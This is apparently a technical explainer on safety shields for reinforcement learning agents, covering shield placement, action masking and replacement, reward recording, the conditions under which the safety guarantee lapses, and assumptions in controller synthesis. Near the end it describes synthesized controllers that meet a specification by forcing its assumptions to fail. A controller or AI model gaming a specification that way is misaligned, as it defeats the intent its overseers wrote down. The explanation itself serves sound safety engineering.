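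Suppose the tank's valve has been closed for a while and the last label was 96, so the game is in state $(\text{C}, 96)$. Someone uses a little water, the next label is 95, and the agent would choose to open the valve. Opening it leads to $(\text{O1}, 95)$, which is losing because a valve that has just opened is safe only up to label 93. Keeping it closed leads to $(\text{C}, 95)$, which is winning.

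- The preemptive shield reads 95 and outputs the set $\{\text{close}\}$. The agent has no other option, so the valve stays closed.
- With a post-posed shield, the agent proposes "open". The shield reads the pair (95, open) and outputs "close" instead.

Either way, the shield moves to $(\text{C}, 95)$. If the label had been 50, the preemptive shield would have listed both actions, and the post-posed shield would have forwarded whichever one the agent chose.

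The post-posed shield has to update its state with the executed action. If a programmer used the proposed action by mistake, the shield would move to $(\text{O1}, 95)$, as if the valve had just opened. If the label then stayed at 95 for another second, the three-second rule would leave "open" as the only safe action in that state. The shield would then open the valve at 95, which it had prevented a second earlier.

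### The same synthesis problem, different agents

Cano and colleagues note that the two shields are synthesized in the same way, because both come directly from the maximally permissive strategy. An engineer can therefore solve one game and decide afterwards where to put the shield. Across all possible agents, the two placements also allow the same traces.

The two placements can give different results for a particular agent. Cano and colleagues describe a preemptive shield as intersecting the set of actions the agent might take with the set of permitted ones. If the agent is a finished controller that always opens the valve at label 95, where the shield forbids opening it, the intersection is empty and the controller has no action left. A post-posed shield would close the valve instead.

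The placements also lead to different behaviour when the agent chooses at random, as most agents do during training. The usual way to build a preemptive shield into such an agent is action masking, which sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the others. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the masked policy as

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \text{ safe}} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for safe } a, \qquad \pi_m(a \mid s) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

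Suppose a robot goes left with probability 0.5, straight on with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.2, and going left is unsafe. The table shows how often it then takes each safe action.

| Shield | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement, "right" as the fixed substitute | 30% | 70% |
| Replacement, random safe substitute | 55% | 45% |

All three robots are equally safe, but they gather different experience. The robot with a fixed substitute mostly explores the right-hand side, only because an engineer picked "right" as the substitute.

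### Ranked proposals

Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions so that the shield has to substitute its own less often. The post-posed shield executes the first safe action on the list and uses its own substitute only if the whole list is unsafe. If the robot ranks left first and straight on second, and only left is unsafe, it goes straight on.

If the agent ranks every action by its Q-value, the agent's estimate of the return that follows from the action, the shield executes the safe action with the highest Q-value and never has to choose a substitute itself. A masked agent would pick the same action when it isn't exploring.

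A ranking also lets the agent learn more from each step. If all $k$ proposals are unsafe, the agent can update its estimates for each of them and for the action the shield executed, making $k+1$ updates in total.

### Rewarding an action that never happened

When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the environment returns a reward for the substitute. The agent can credit the substitute with this reward as usual, but it must also decide how to treat the action it originally proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options.

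The agent can assign a negative reward to an unsafe action it proposes, and so learn to avoid such actions without ever carrying one out. However, it is not guaranteed to learn this in every situation. If it never proposed opening the valve at label 95 during training, it was never punished for that and may still propose it later.

The agent can also assign the substitute's reward to the action it proposed. In the tank, "open" at label 95 then gets the same reward as "close", because the valve stays closed in both cases. The agent therefore learns no preference between the two, and its final policy may well contain the unsafe action.

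With either option, the shield has to stay on after training. A preemptive shield has to stay on too, because a masked agent has never tried the forbidden actions, so its estimates for them are arbitrary.

Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways of recording a step in which the shield replaces the agent's action. In the tank example, where the agent proposes "open", the shield executes "close" and the environment returns the reward $r$, the agent would learn from the following data under each method.

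| Name | What the agent records |
|---|---|
| Naive | "open" earned $r$ |
| Adaption penalty | "open" earned $r$ minus a penalty |
| Safe action | "close" earned $r$ |
| Both | "open" earned $r$ minus a penalty, and "close" earned $r$ |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the executed action, because otherwise the shield disrupts the link between actions and their rewards. This is sound advice for Q-learning, which can learn from actions another policy chose. It is riskier for on-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which assume that their training data come from the agent's current policy, because the shield may substitute an action that this policy would almost never take.

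### What each placement requires

A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions. Masked versions of PPO and deep Q-learning exist, and the drone demonstrations in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* use masked PPO. Adapting an algorithm that has no masked version can be difficult.

Masking also affects how the agent learns. A Q-learning agent updates its estimate for an action using the best Q-value available in the next state. With a mask, Krasowski and colleagues take this maximum over safe actions only:

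$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \text{ safe in } s'} Q(s',a').$$

If the maximum included forbidden actions, the agent could overrate a state because of an action that it can never take there.

A post-posed shield works with any learning algorithm, and with a policy that has stopped learning and was never designed for a shield. The policy needs no information about the shield. Pranger and Könighofer offer both placements in their library as environment wrappers, and warn that the post-posed shield's corrections can bias what the agent learns.

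Replacement can also take less computation than masking when a program checks actions at run time instead of looking them up in a precomputed table, because it requires only a check of the proposed action and one known safe alternative, while a mask requires a check of every action.

An agent that is still learning should observe the shield's state along with the environment's. At label 50, for example, the agent can open the valve if it has been closed for three seconds but not if it has been closed for one. If the agent observes only the water level, the same action will sometimes work and sometimes not, for no reason the agent can observe. Algorithms that converge in ordinary decision processes also converge with either kind of shield if the shield's choices stay fixed over time and the agent observes the shield's state.

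### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four settings, starting with two grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order. The robot learned by tabular Q-learning, with a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking a safety rule.

The smaller grid had 9 by 9 cells, with walls and four bombs. Synthesizing a shield for the wall and bomb rules took 2 seconds. The larger grid had 15 by 9 cells and an opponent that circled the centre. Synthesizing a shield against collisions took 0.6 seconds. In both cases the abstraction was an exact model of the grid.

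Only unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. Extra updates may explain part of this speedup, because a robot that proposed an unsafe action updated at least two actions at once, and up to four when it ranked three actions.

On the larger grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe proposals found the best path. Robots that proposed a single action, or that received punishments, ended up with a worse path. So how a shield and an agent interact can determine whether the agent finds the best policy, even when the safety rule and the winning region stay the same.

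In the driving experiment, a car had to circle a block clockwise in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, chose among eight headings. The preemptive and the post-posed shield each took 2 seconds to synthesize. The unshielded car improved over time but was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed.

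In *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine that collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced this rule and kept the submarine from surfacing without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The agent learned from screen images alone, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers from the simulator. The shielded agent obeyed both rules and scored about as well as the unshielded one. A shield on a real submarine would have to get this information from sensors.

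For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues chose an energy function with several local minima, so that an agent could easily settle on a mediocre water level. They trained agents with Q-learning and with SARSA, a similar method that learns the value of the policy the agent is following. All the agents found an optimal policy, but those with a post-posed shield did so much faster.

These results show that shields can work with quite different learning algorithms. However, none of the reported experiments compares a preemptive shield with a post-posed one, so the results don't establish which placement is better.

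### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues made such a comparison, and included projection as a third method. Projection is a form of replacement for continuous actions, such as steering angles or motor thrust, in which the substitute is the safe action closest to the proposal:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{b \text{ safe}} \; \lVert b - a \rVert.$$

They tested the methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms, two with discrete actions, and ran training ten times for each configuration. All three methods used the same precomputed set of safe states, which served the same purpose as the winning region but was not computed by solving a finite game.

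No agent using any of the three methods left the safe states. The unshielded agents kept violating the limits even after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement with a random safe action earned more reward on average than masking or projection, and it intervened less often than projection.

Masking may deserve a better ranking than it got. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to invent a masking method, which maps the full range of actions into a box of safe ones. The box must have the same centre as the full range, so it can leave out many safe actions. With discrete actions, where a mask just removes the unsafe ones, they found that masking was easy to implement and performed well. Game-based shields have a finite set of actions, so the discrete result is more relevant to them.

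Projection always puts the action on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions in the next step, and a series of unsafe proposals can quickly narrow the choice further. Small numerical errors also made some of the optimization problems unsolvable, and the agent then needed a backup controller.

How replaced actions were recorded also affected the results. For both replacement and projection, the adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and these agents outperformed the average unshielded agent. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, especially for PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement changes the action more, so the current policy is less likely to have chosen the executed action. They recommend the adaption penalty where possible, and would record only the executed action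 if the algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from other policies' actions.

### Why different proposals can look the same to the agent

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) explains why penalties help. Several unsafe proposals can lead to the same executed action and therefore the same reward, a problem the paper calls action aliasing.

Suppose the safe steering commands range from −1 to 1, the best command is 0.5, and the agent proposes 3. The shield executes 1. If the agent tries 2 or 4, the shield still executes 1 and the reward is the same. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of a learned value function, called the critic. Here the critic should be flat for every proposal above 1, so the agent has no indication that it should steer less.

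A penalty of $w\,(a-\tilde a)^2$ for the distance between the proposal $a$ and the executed action $\tilde a$ restores the slope. The penalty is $4w$ for a proposal of 3 and only $w$ for a proposal of 2, so the agent moves back towards the safe range, where the ordinary reward can guide it to 0.5.

Markgraf and colleagues also ask whether the learning algorithm should treat the projection as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. They prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. For a common class of algorithms with random policies, every training update is also identical. The choice matters for algorithms with deterministic policies. If the projection is part of the policy, the algorithm must differentiate through it, and the derivative is exactly zero in the direction that leads back to the safe set. If the projection is part of the environment, the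 gradient in that direction depends on the critic's accuracy, and an imperfect critic may provide a large enough gradient to follow.

Their experiments covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task, with seven training runs each. With the deterministic algorithm TD3 and no penalties, treating the projection as part of the environment was clearly better than putting it inside the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the two were close. Several runs with the projection inside the policy failed to converge. With suitable penalty terms, the best version of the projection inside the policy matched or beat the environment version with penalties on all four tasks, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

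Penalties slightly reduced the performance of the algorithm with a random policy on the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. Penalizing proposals that are only just unsafe can push an agent away from such a path. A similar effect may explain why robots with penalties missed the best path on the larger grid of Alshiekh and colleagues. On the pendulum and the quadrotor, by contrast, the target state lies well inside the safe set, so avoiding the edge has little effect on performance.

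Aliasing can affect any post-posed shield that uses the same substitute for several proposals. Masking avoids this problem because the agent never proposes a forbidden action.

### Choosing the substitute

All substitute actions that keep the system in $W$ are equally safe, so the engineer can choose one that helps the agent. Pranger and Könighofer let the user supply a function that picks the substitute. It might return a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests choosing an action similar to the one the agent proposed.

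The evidence on which choice is best is mixed. Krasowski and colleagues found that a fixed backup controller combined with a penalty was among the best methods in their tests, but they think random safe actions may sometimes do better. They also cite a study of energy management in which the backup controller beat random sampling. They left open how much the choice matters on harder tasks.

On some tasks, a poor substitute action can prevent the agent from ever finishing. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid and then put new obstacles in its path. The unshielded agent ran into them. A shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" prevented the collisions, but the agent stayed stuck in front of an obstacle because its policy kept proposing the same blocked move.

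Their own shield uses simulation to look for a better substitute. It checks whether the agent's policy would remain safe for the next $N$ steps. If not, it makes a temporary copy of the Q-values for nearby states and updates the copy with simulated moves, in which the shield corrects every unsafe action. After a final safety check, the agent takes the action with the best updated value.

With $N=0$ the agent still got caught in a loop, but with $N=1$ it found a way around the obstacles. Its paths were about 6% longer than the shortest possible, averaged over several starting positions. Retraining the agent in the changed grid produced the shortest path, but took many more training episodes.

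In another test, a gate that had been open during training was closed until the third time step. The "stop" shield performed best because the agent waited at the gate and walked through as soon as it opened. The predictive shield took about 6% more steps than necessary, and the retrained agent took 35% more. If the gate had stayed closed much longer, waiting would have been the wrong choice.

The predictive shield needs a model to run its simulations, and it takes more computing time. On the grid with obstacles, computing time per step rose from 1.15 seconds with $N=1$ to 1.76 seconds with $N=2$. The shield also no longer interferes minimally, since it may overrule an action that is safe now if the policy would propose an unsafe one a step later.

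## What the safety guarantee says and when it lapses

Masks and substitute actions affect how well an agent learns, but the safety of both kinds of shield rests on the same theorem. Alshiekh and colleagues prove it in detail for preemptive shields and note that the argument for post-posed ones is similar. It has three assumptions:

- The abstraction is sound, so it stays in its safe states $F_M$ on every trace the real environment can produce.
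- The shield reads the correct label $f(s_t)$ at every step $t$.
- Play starts in the winning region $W$.

Under these assumptions, every trace that the agent, the shield and the environment produce together satisfies the rule, and the shield offers at least one action at every step.

### The proof

Let $g_t = (q_t, q_{M,t})$ be the game state at step $t$. Play starts in $W$ and never leaves it, because some action always leads back into $W$ and the shield permits no others. Since $W$ contains only states that count as safe in the game, at every step

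$$q_t \in F \quad \text{or} \quad q_{M,t} \notin F_M.$$

Either the trace so far obeys the rule, or the environment has behaved in a way the abstraction does not allow. If the abstraction is sound and the labels are correct, the environment never behaves that way, so the trace always obeys the rule.

The proof doesn't use rewards, probabilities or the learning algorithm, so the guarantee holds for an untrained agent from its first action. The environment doesn't have to be Markov, as long as its traces fit the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that the agent receives the shield's state as an input, but only their results about learning depend on this assumption.

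The argument uses soundness only in its last step. Even if the model is wrong, play stays in $W$ and the shield still offers actions, so neither is evidence that the model is right.

### How the tank can still overflow

In each of the following cases the shield permits every action the agent takes, nobody is using water, and the tank overflows.

| Fault | True level, second by second | When the abstraction leaves its safe states |
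|---|---|---|
| Inflow is 3 litres per second, valve opens at 93 | 93, 96, 99, overflow | two seconds before the overflow |
| Inflow is 2.4 litres per second, valve opens at 93 | 93, 95.4, 97.8, overflow | at the overflow |
| Valve closes a second late, agent leaves it open at 97 | 97, 99, overflow | at the overflow |
| Gauge reads 2 litres too low, valve opens at a true 95 | 95, 97, 99, overflow | never |
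| Gauge is stuck at 50, valve stays open | rises until the tank is full | never |

The first three faults make the abstraction unsound. With an inflow of 3 litres, the mismatch shows after one second, but by then the agent must break part of the rule, either by closing the valve before its three seconds are up or by letting the tank overflow. With an inflow of 2.4 litres, rounding hides the excess until the last second. Alshiekh and colleagues write that the safety automaton can reach its error state only after the abstraction has reached its own, but the table shows that both can happen in the same step, so an engineer can't count on an early warning.

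The gauge faults are worse because the shield and the safety automaton both read the gauge. A gauge stuck at 50 fits the model, since people may be using water exactly as fast as it flows in. The shield's log would show no violations, whatever the actual water level. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that a shield can keep the system out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

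The assumption about the start fails if someone switches the shield on when the tank is already full. Under the earlier repair, a first label of 100 moves the game to the paradise state, so this shield would be there from the first second.

The guarantee still holds when real flows differ from the engineer's figures, as long as the abstraction allows every trace that results. For example, if 3 litres flow in while someone uses 1, the level rises by 2, which the abstraction allows.

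### The paradise state in operation

In the game, every action taken in the paradise state leads back to it, so the maximally permissive strategy allows all actions there, whatever the label. The basic shield therefore stops protecting the tank as soon as the environment contradicts the model, and never starts again. From then on, a preemptive shield lists every action, and a post-posed shield forwards every proposal. The basic shield also has no output that could report that protection has stopped.

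A trivial fault is enough to end the guarantee. Suppose the gauge jumps once from 50 to 53 litres while the valve is open and then works normally. The tank is in no danger at that point, but an hour later the shield will let the agent open the valve when the tank holds 99 litres.

The cause is the form of the requirement, "if the assumptions hold, the rule holds". Once an assumption fails, this statement is true whatever the system does. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give the example of a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane appears, a synthesized controller may stop serving planes altogether. Ignoring the extra plane or responding a little more slowly would be better, but the specification doesn't rank either above stopping service.

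### Raising an alarm and falling back

The abstraction already checks every step, so to add an alarm the engineer only has to connect a signal to the paradise state. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes a controller monitor, which checks the agent's actions, from a model monitor, which checks whether the real system still follows the model. A game-based shield contains both, but the basic construction does not use the model monitor's result.

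For systems described by differential equations, the ModelPlex method derives both monitors from a verified model and proves them correct, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains. No such monitor can detect a mismatch that doesn't affect the labels, so neither gauge fault in the table would trigger the alarm.

The shield then needs a fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available. The theorem doesn't cover these fallbacks, and they have to be chosen carefully. If the inflow is 3 litres per second, immediately closing the valve prevents the flood but causes some wear. If the valve then stays closed, the tank will eventually run dry.

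The shield can resume after a temporary fault. When the gauge has jumped to 53 and the valve is free to close, the matching game state is $(\text{O}, 53)$. This state lies in $W$, so the theorem applies again if the environment follows the model from then on. The safety automaton has to keep running in the meantime to record how long the valve has been open, so an engineer who wants this option can't merge all the paradise states into one.

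The 2014 paper by Bloem and colleagues describes similar recovery transitions for synthesized controllers, as well as controllers that hand over to a human operator when the environment is about to force a violation. The operator needs notice, so the controller must alert the operator a minimum number of steps before any state in which it might fail.

### Leaving room for error

An abstraction that allows more environment behaviour can prevent many mismatches. If the engineer allows an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the agent may switch the valve on only at 90 litres or below, instead of 93, and leave it on only at 96 or below, instead of 97. These stricter limits protect against both inflow faults in the table. A shield exists for inflows of up to 32 litres per second, but not for 33, because even a nearly empty tank could then fill up in the three seconds for which the valve must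 stay open.

Some faults are too rare to model as moves the environment may make at every step. If the valve could ignore every command to close, no shield would exist. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) studies games in which the agent's move occasionally goes wrong, with no assumption about how often. It measures a state's resilience by the number of such disturbances needed to make the agent lose. When the valve is open and free to close, a single failed command at 99 litres makes the agent lose, but the agent can survive one at 97 and two at 95. An optimally resilient strategy withstands as many disturbances as possible from every state. Dallal, Neider and Tabuada had already shown how to compute such strategies for safety games, and the 2017 paper extends this to many other kinds of game with modest extra computation.

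This resilience makes a shield less permissive. To guarantee safety despite one failed command to close the valve, the shield would have to forbid switching it on above 91 litres or leaving it on above 95.

Another way to hedge is to use several models. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of candidate models and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. The algorithm discards any candidate that an observation contradicts, which may allow the agent more actions. The agent can also choose actions that help rule out candidates. Suppose the candidates for the tank are an inflow of exactly 1, 2 or 3 litres per second. If the reading rises by only one litre in a second, the inflow can't be 3, because people use at most one litre per second. The method still requires one of the candidates to be right.

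### Repairing the model after a violation

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and change the specification during operation. When a checker detects a broken assumption, the system pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. If no shield exists under the weaker assumptions, it weakens the rule as well. It then synthesizes a new shield. (Shields can also use models learned from data, as in the work of Waga and colleagues.)

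One test involves a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water has been high and must be off after methane has been present. The model assumes that high water and methane never coincide, but in the test runs they sometimes did, which left the original shield with no permitted action. One version let the agent's choice through in such cases, much as a shield does in paradise. That version obeyed the rule throughout training but failed in every test run. The adaptive shield succeeded in every run and earned only slightly less reward.

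"Success" here means obeying the repaired rule, which requires pumping only when there is no methane. This compromise is sensible, but allowing the pump to run in methane would also have resolved the conflict, so a person should check which part of a rule the repair gives up. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) points out that dropping all assumptions and requirements is a trivial repair, since it makes every behaviour acceptable.

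In a second test, on *Seaquest*, the submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast below a certain level. Shields built for the old rate failed in almost every episode, while the adaptive shield never let the oxygen run out. It dropped only the goals of reaching certain depths, which the submarine could no longer do safely.

Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may already have lapsed when the checker detects the violation, and that the repair loop can become slow for large specifications. Repair therefore works best where the system can safely pause until the new shield is ready, which a car travelling at 30 metres per second can't do.

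### Shields that act on old or uncertain information

Sensors and networks add delay, so a shield often has to decide using an old label. If the tank's readings arrive a second late and the shield reads 97 with the valve open, the level may already be 99, and another second of inflow could cause an overflow.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) includes the observation delay in the game. If the worst-case delay is $\delta$ steps, the shield has the state from $\delta$ steps ago and stores the $\delta$ actions since. It permits an action only if the agent can stay safe from every state the environment might have reached by now. A direct translation into an ordinary game grows exponentially with $\delta$. The algorithm therefore solves the game for a delay of 0, then 1, and so on, removing losing states each time, because a state that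 is losing under a short delay is also losing under a longer one.

A delay of one second changes two of the four limits for the tank. The agent may leave the valve on only if the last reading was 95 or below, instead of 97, and leave it off only if the last reading was 3 or above, instead of 2. The limits for switching stay at 93 and 4, because the level can't have risen while the valve was closed or fallen while it was open. A valve that always responds one second late needs the same limits, so this shield would also have prevented the third overflow in the table.

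Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, two cars approach an intersection, and the game has over a million states. Synthesis took 13 seconds for a one-step delay (half a second) and 167 seconds for a three-step delay. The shields prevented collisions in every scenario tested, but they braked earlier as the delay grew.

The effect of the delay was clearer on a grid where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. A delay of three steps reduced the robot's average score from 42.5 to 26.8 and raised interventions from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps.

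In another CARLA scenario, with pedestrians, discretization errors occasionally took the game into states where the shield permitted no action. The theorem rules this out, so the model did not quite match the simulator. The car still never broke the safety rule, perhaps because the model was designed to overestimate acceleration and underestimate braking power.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) treats misread labels similarly. The perception system returns a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. This probability applies to each step, so the overall protection weakens as steps accumulate. If each set has a 99% chance of containing the true state and errors are independent, the chance that a hundred sets all contain it is about 37%.

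### Is a conditional guarantee worth having?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) recommends guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. It proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system safe relative to the model. The model need not be complete, but it should cover every effect that matters for the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible. A shield lets people rely on a small model they can check instead of a neural network that nobody can. The tank's model, for example, consists of a few figures that a plumber could check.

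In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* counts this talk as one of the two most substantive critiques. People who work on synthesis share some of the concern. Neider and colleagues write that modelling often places "an insurmountable burden" on engineers, because real environments are complex or partly unknown at design time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, co-written by several of the method's inventors, lists how to obtain a reliable world model as an open question.

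The objection matters little for a water tank, but it is serious on a city street. The pedestrian model in the CARLA tests assumes that a person moves at most one metre per half second (2 metres per second). A child running after a ball moves faster than that, so the guarantee does not cover the child. Anyone who reads the model can find this limit, which is an advantage over a neural network, but solving the game does not reveal that the limit is too low. An engineer can quickly raise it, but the car will then also brake earlier for people who are only walking.

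## The price of treating the environment as an opponent

Raising the pedestrian speed in the model makes the car brake earlier for every pedestrian, because a safety game doesn't account for how often people run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that treating improbable and likely events alike may be overly conservative.

### One improbable gust

Suppose a drone flies over a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Buildings stand just east of column 10, and the drone must never hit one. Each second it moves to a neighbouring cell or hovers. There is then a 1% chance that a gust pushes it two cells east, except in column 1, which a wall shelters from the wind.

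Without gusts, every cell is winning because the drone can hover. When gusts are possible, the environment in the game can send one every second. Each second, a drone flying west moves one cell and is blown back two, so it drifts east until it crashes. It can escape only from column 2, where a single move takes it into the shelter. Columns 3 to 10, which contain 80 of the 100 cells, are therefore losing. If the drone starts in column 1, the shield keeps it there forever, because a gust in column 2 would carry it to column 4.

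The actual risk of a crash varies enormously across the losing cells. A drone that heads straight for the shelter from column 10 crashes with a probability of about 1%. From column 3, a crash takes at least eight gusts and has a probability of about $10^{-16}$. The ranks in the attractor partly reflect this difference (1 for column 10, 8 for column 3), but the shield doesn't use them. The shield would also be the same if the probability of a gust were one in a billion.

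### Where the caution comes from

Some of a shield's caution is justified. The tank's 93-litre limit for switching the valve on guards against full inflow while nobody is using water, which can realistically happen when the house is empty.

Some of it comes from spurious behaviours in a coarse model, as with the tank's 25-litre cells, and smaller cells cure it.

A finer grid would not help the drone, because every gust in the model is physically possible. The problem is that the game's opponent always picks the worst move for the drone's current position, while real wind is not directed against it. The engineer can restrict the opponent with further assumptions, or use a probabilistic shield, which accepts a bounded risk.

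The environment's winning strategy helps to tell these cases apart. If the real system could never produce the sequence of moves that strategy generates, the model is too coarse. If it could, but only through a long run of coincidences, treating the environment as an opponent is probably too pessimistic.

### The drone demonstrations

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by several of the originators of shielding, shows the benefit and the drawback of worst-case reasoning. The agent controls a simulated drone that has to deliver a package on a grid. It receives a reward for arriving, a penalty for violating safety and a small penalty for each step.

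In the first demonstration, a second drone shares the airspace, and in the model that drone actively tries to collide with the agent's drone. On average over five training runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. The shielded agent never collided and reached that reward in a fraction of the time. The shield handled collision avoidance, which was the hard part of the task.

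Pranger and Könighofer found a similar benefit even though their opponent followed a fixed patrol route, while the shield guarded against one that could move adversarially. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid getting caught.

The second drone demonstration replaces the pursuer with wind. Each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5%. A shield allows an action if the drone can then keep its risk of crashing within 20 steps at or below a threshold, set to 0, 3% or 5%. With a threshold of 0, the shield blocks the same actions as the game would, provided that whenever the environment can force a crash, it can do so within 20 steps.

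| Agent | Learned route |
|---|---|
| No shield | the shortest, through a narrow gap close to the buildings |
| 3% or 5% risk allowed | between the buildings, at a slightly greater distance |
| No risk allowed | the longest, all the way around a building |

The agents that were allowed some risk learned faster and collected more reward than both the unshielded agent and the zero-risk one, but they had more safety violations than the zero-risk agent. The shield applies its risk thresholds separately at each step, so an agent that repeatedly takes small risks can exceed a 5% risk over a whole flight. The article makes the same point with another example.

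The geometry probably explains why caution was worthwhile in one grid and not in the other. An agent with room to dodge a pursuer can guard against it with little loss of performance. In the windy grid, the only short routes passed places where a single gust could cause a crash.

### Restricting the opponent with assumptions

An engineer can often rule out the worst sequences without using probabilities. Suppose the air is always calm for at least a second after a gust:

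$$G(\text{gust} \to X\,\neg\text{gust}).$$

The abstraction now needs one extra bit of memory to record whether there was a gust in the last second. A drone that keeps flying west loses a column in a gusty second and regains it in the calm second that must follow, so it can hold its position from column 9 or anywhere west of it. This reduces the losing columns from eight to one, column 10, where the cells are losing only when a gust is possible. The shield lets the drone fly as far east as column 8, or column 9 in the second after a gust.

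The assumption has to be true, though. If gusts are independent, with a probability of 1% each second, the chance of two in a row within an hour is about 30%. Once that happens, the game enters the paradise state, and the basic shield lets the drone do anything from then on.

The repair algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues can find assumptions automatically. For safety rules, it first computes all states from which the agent and the environment could keep the rule if they cooperated. It then forbids every environment move that leads out of this set of states. They prove that these moves form the unique smallest set of forbidden moves that makes the game winnable from all those states without restricting the agent, and that the algorithm takes polynomial time.

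For the drone, the algorithm would forbid gusts whenever the drone is in column 9 or 10, because only those gusts push it into a building. All ten columns are then winning. This meets every formal criterion, but it amounts to assuming that the wind never blows the drone into a building. An engineer can use the algorithm to find what would have to be true for a shield to exist, but whether it is true depends on the actual wind.

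Later work refines what counts as a good assumption. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2016) gives an algorithm for computing optimal assumptions that the environment can ensure by itself. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) builds assumptions from simple templates, such as forbidding the environment to make a certain move or allowing that move only finitely often.

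### Assumptions in GR(1) form

Many synthesis tools accept assumptions in a format called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1):

$$\Big(\theta^e \land G\rho^e \land \bigwedge_i GF\,J^e_i\Big) \;\to\; \Big(\theta^s \land G\rho^s \land \bigwedge_j GF\,J^s_j\Big).$$

The left side describes the environment and the right side describes the system. On each side, $\theta$ restricts the initial state, $\rho$ restricts each step, and each $J$ must hold infinitely often. The rule about gusts is an example of $\rho^e$. Solving a GR(1) game takes time at most quadratic in its size, while synthesis from arbitrary temporal-logic formulas can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

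In the mine pump example of Georgescu and colleagues, the assumption that high water and methane never occur together is a step assumption, $G(\neg\text{highwater} \lor \neg\text{methane})$. Without it, the environment could win in a single round by producing both, because the pump would then have to be on and off at once.

Their repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane, but they also want high water always to clear eventually. Now the environment can win by keeping methane in the mine forever. They therefore add the assumption

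$$GF(\neg\text{methane} \land X\,\neg\text{methane}),$$

which promises two successive steps without methane again and again. In their model, two steps of pumping are enough to clear the water. The pump has no effect on methane, so the controller cannot make this assumption false. But no run-time checker can detect a violation of it either, because however long the methane has lasted, it may still clear later.

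### Winning by making the assumptions false

A system can also satisfy such an implication by breaking the assumptions itself. Bloem and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise either by winning or by injuring one of the team's players in the last few minutes.

In one formal example, a system must grant each request in the next step, assuming that requests keep coming forever and that the environment never repeats a request before it receives a grant. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the environment must either stop sending requests or repeat one before receiving a grant, and either choice violates an assumption.

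GR(1) tools avoid this trick by requiring the system to keep its own step rules for as long as the environment keeps its step assumptions. Refusing the first grant would break such a rule before the environment had broken an assumption. But if the system only has to grant each request eventually, waiting never breaks a step rule, so the trick still works.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that real tools produce such solutions. In its example, two robots share a maze of two rows and three columns, and only the middle column connects the rows. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells. The other robot starts in the lower left cell and is assumed to keep visiting the lower left and upper right cells.

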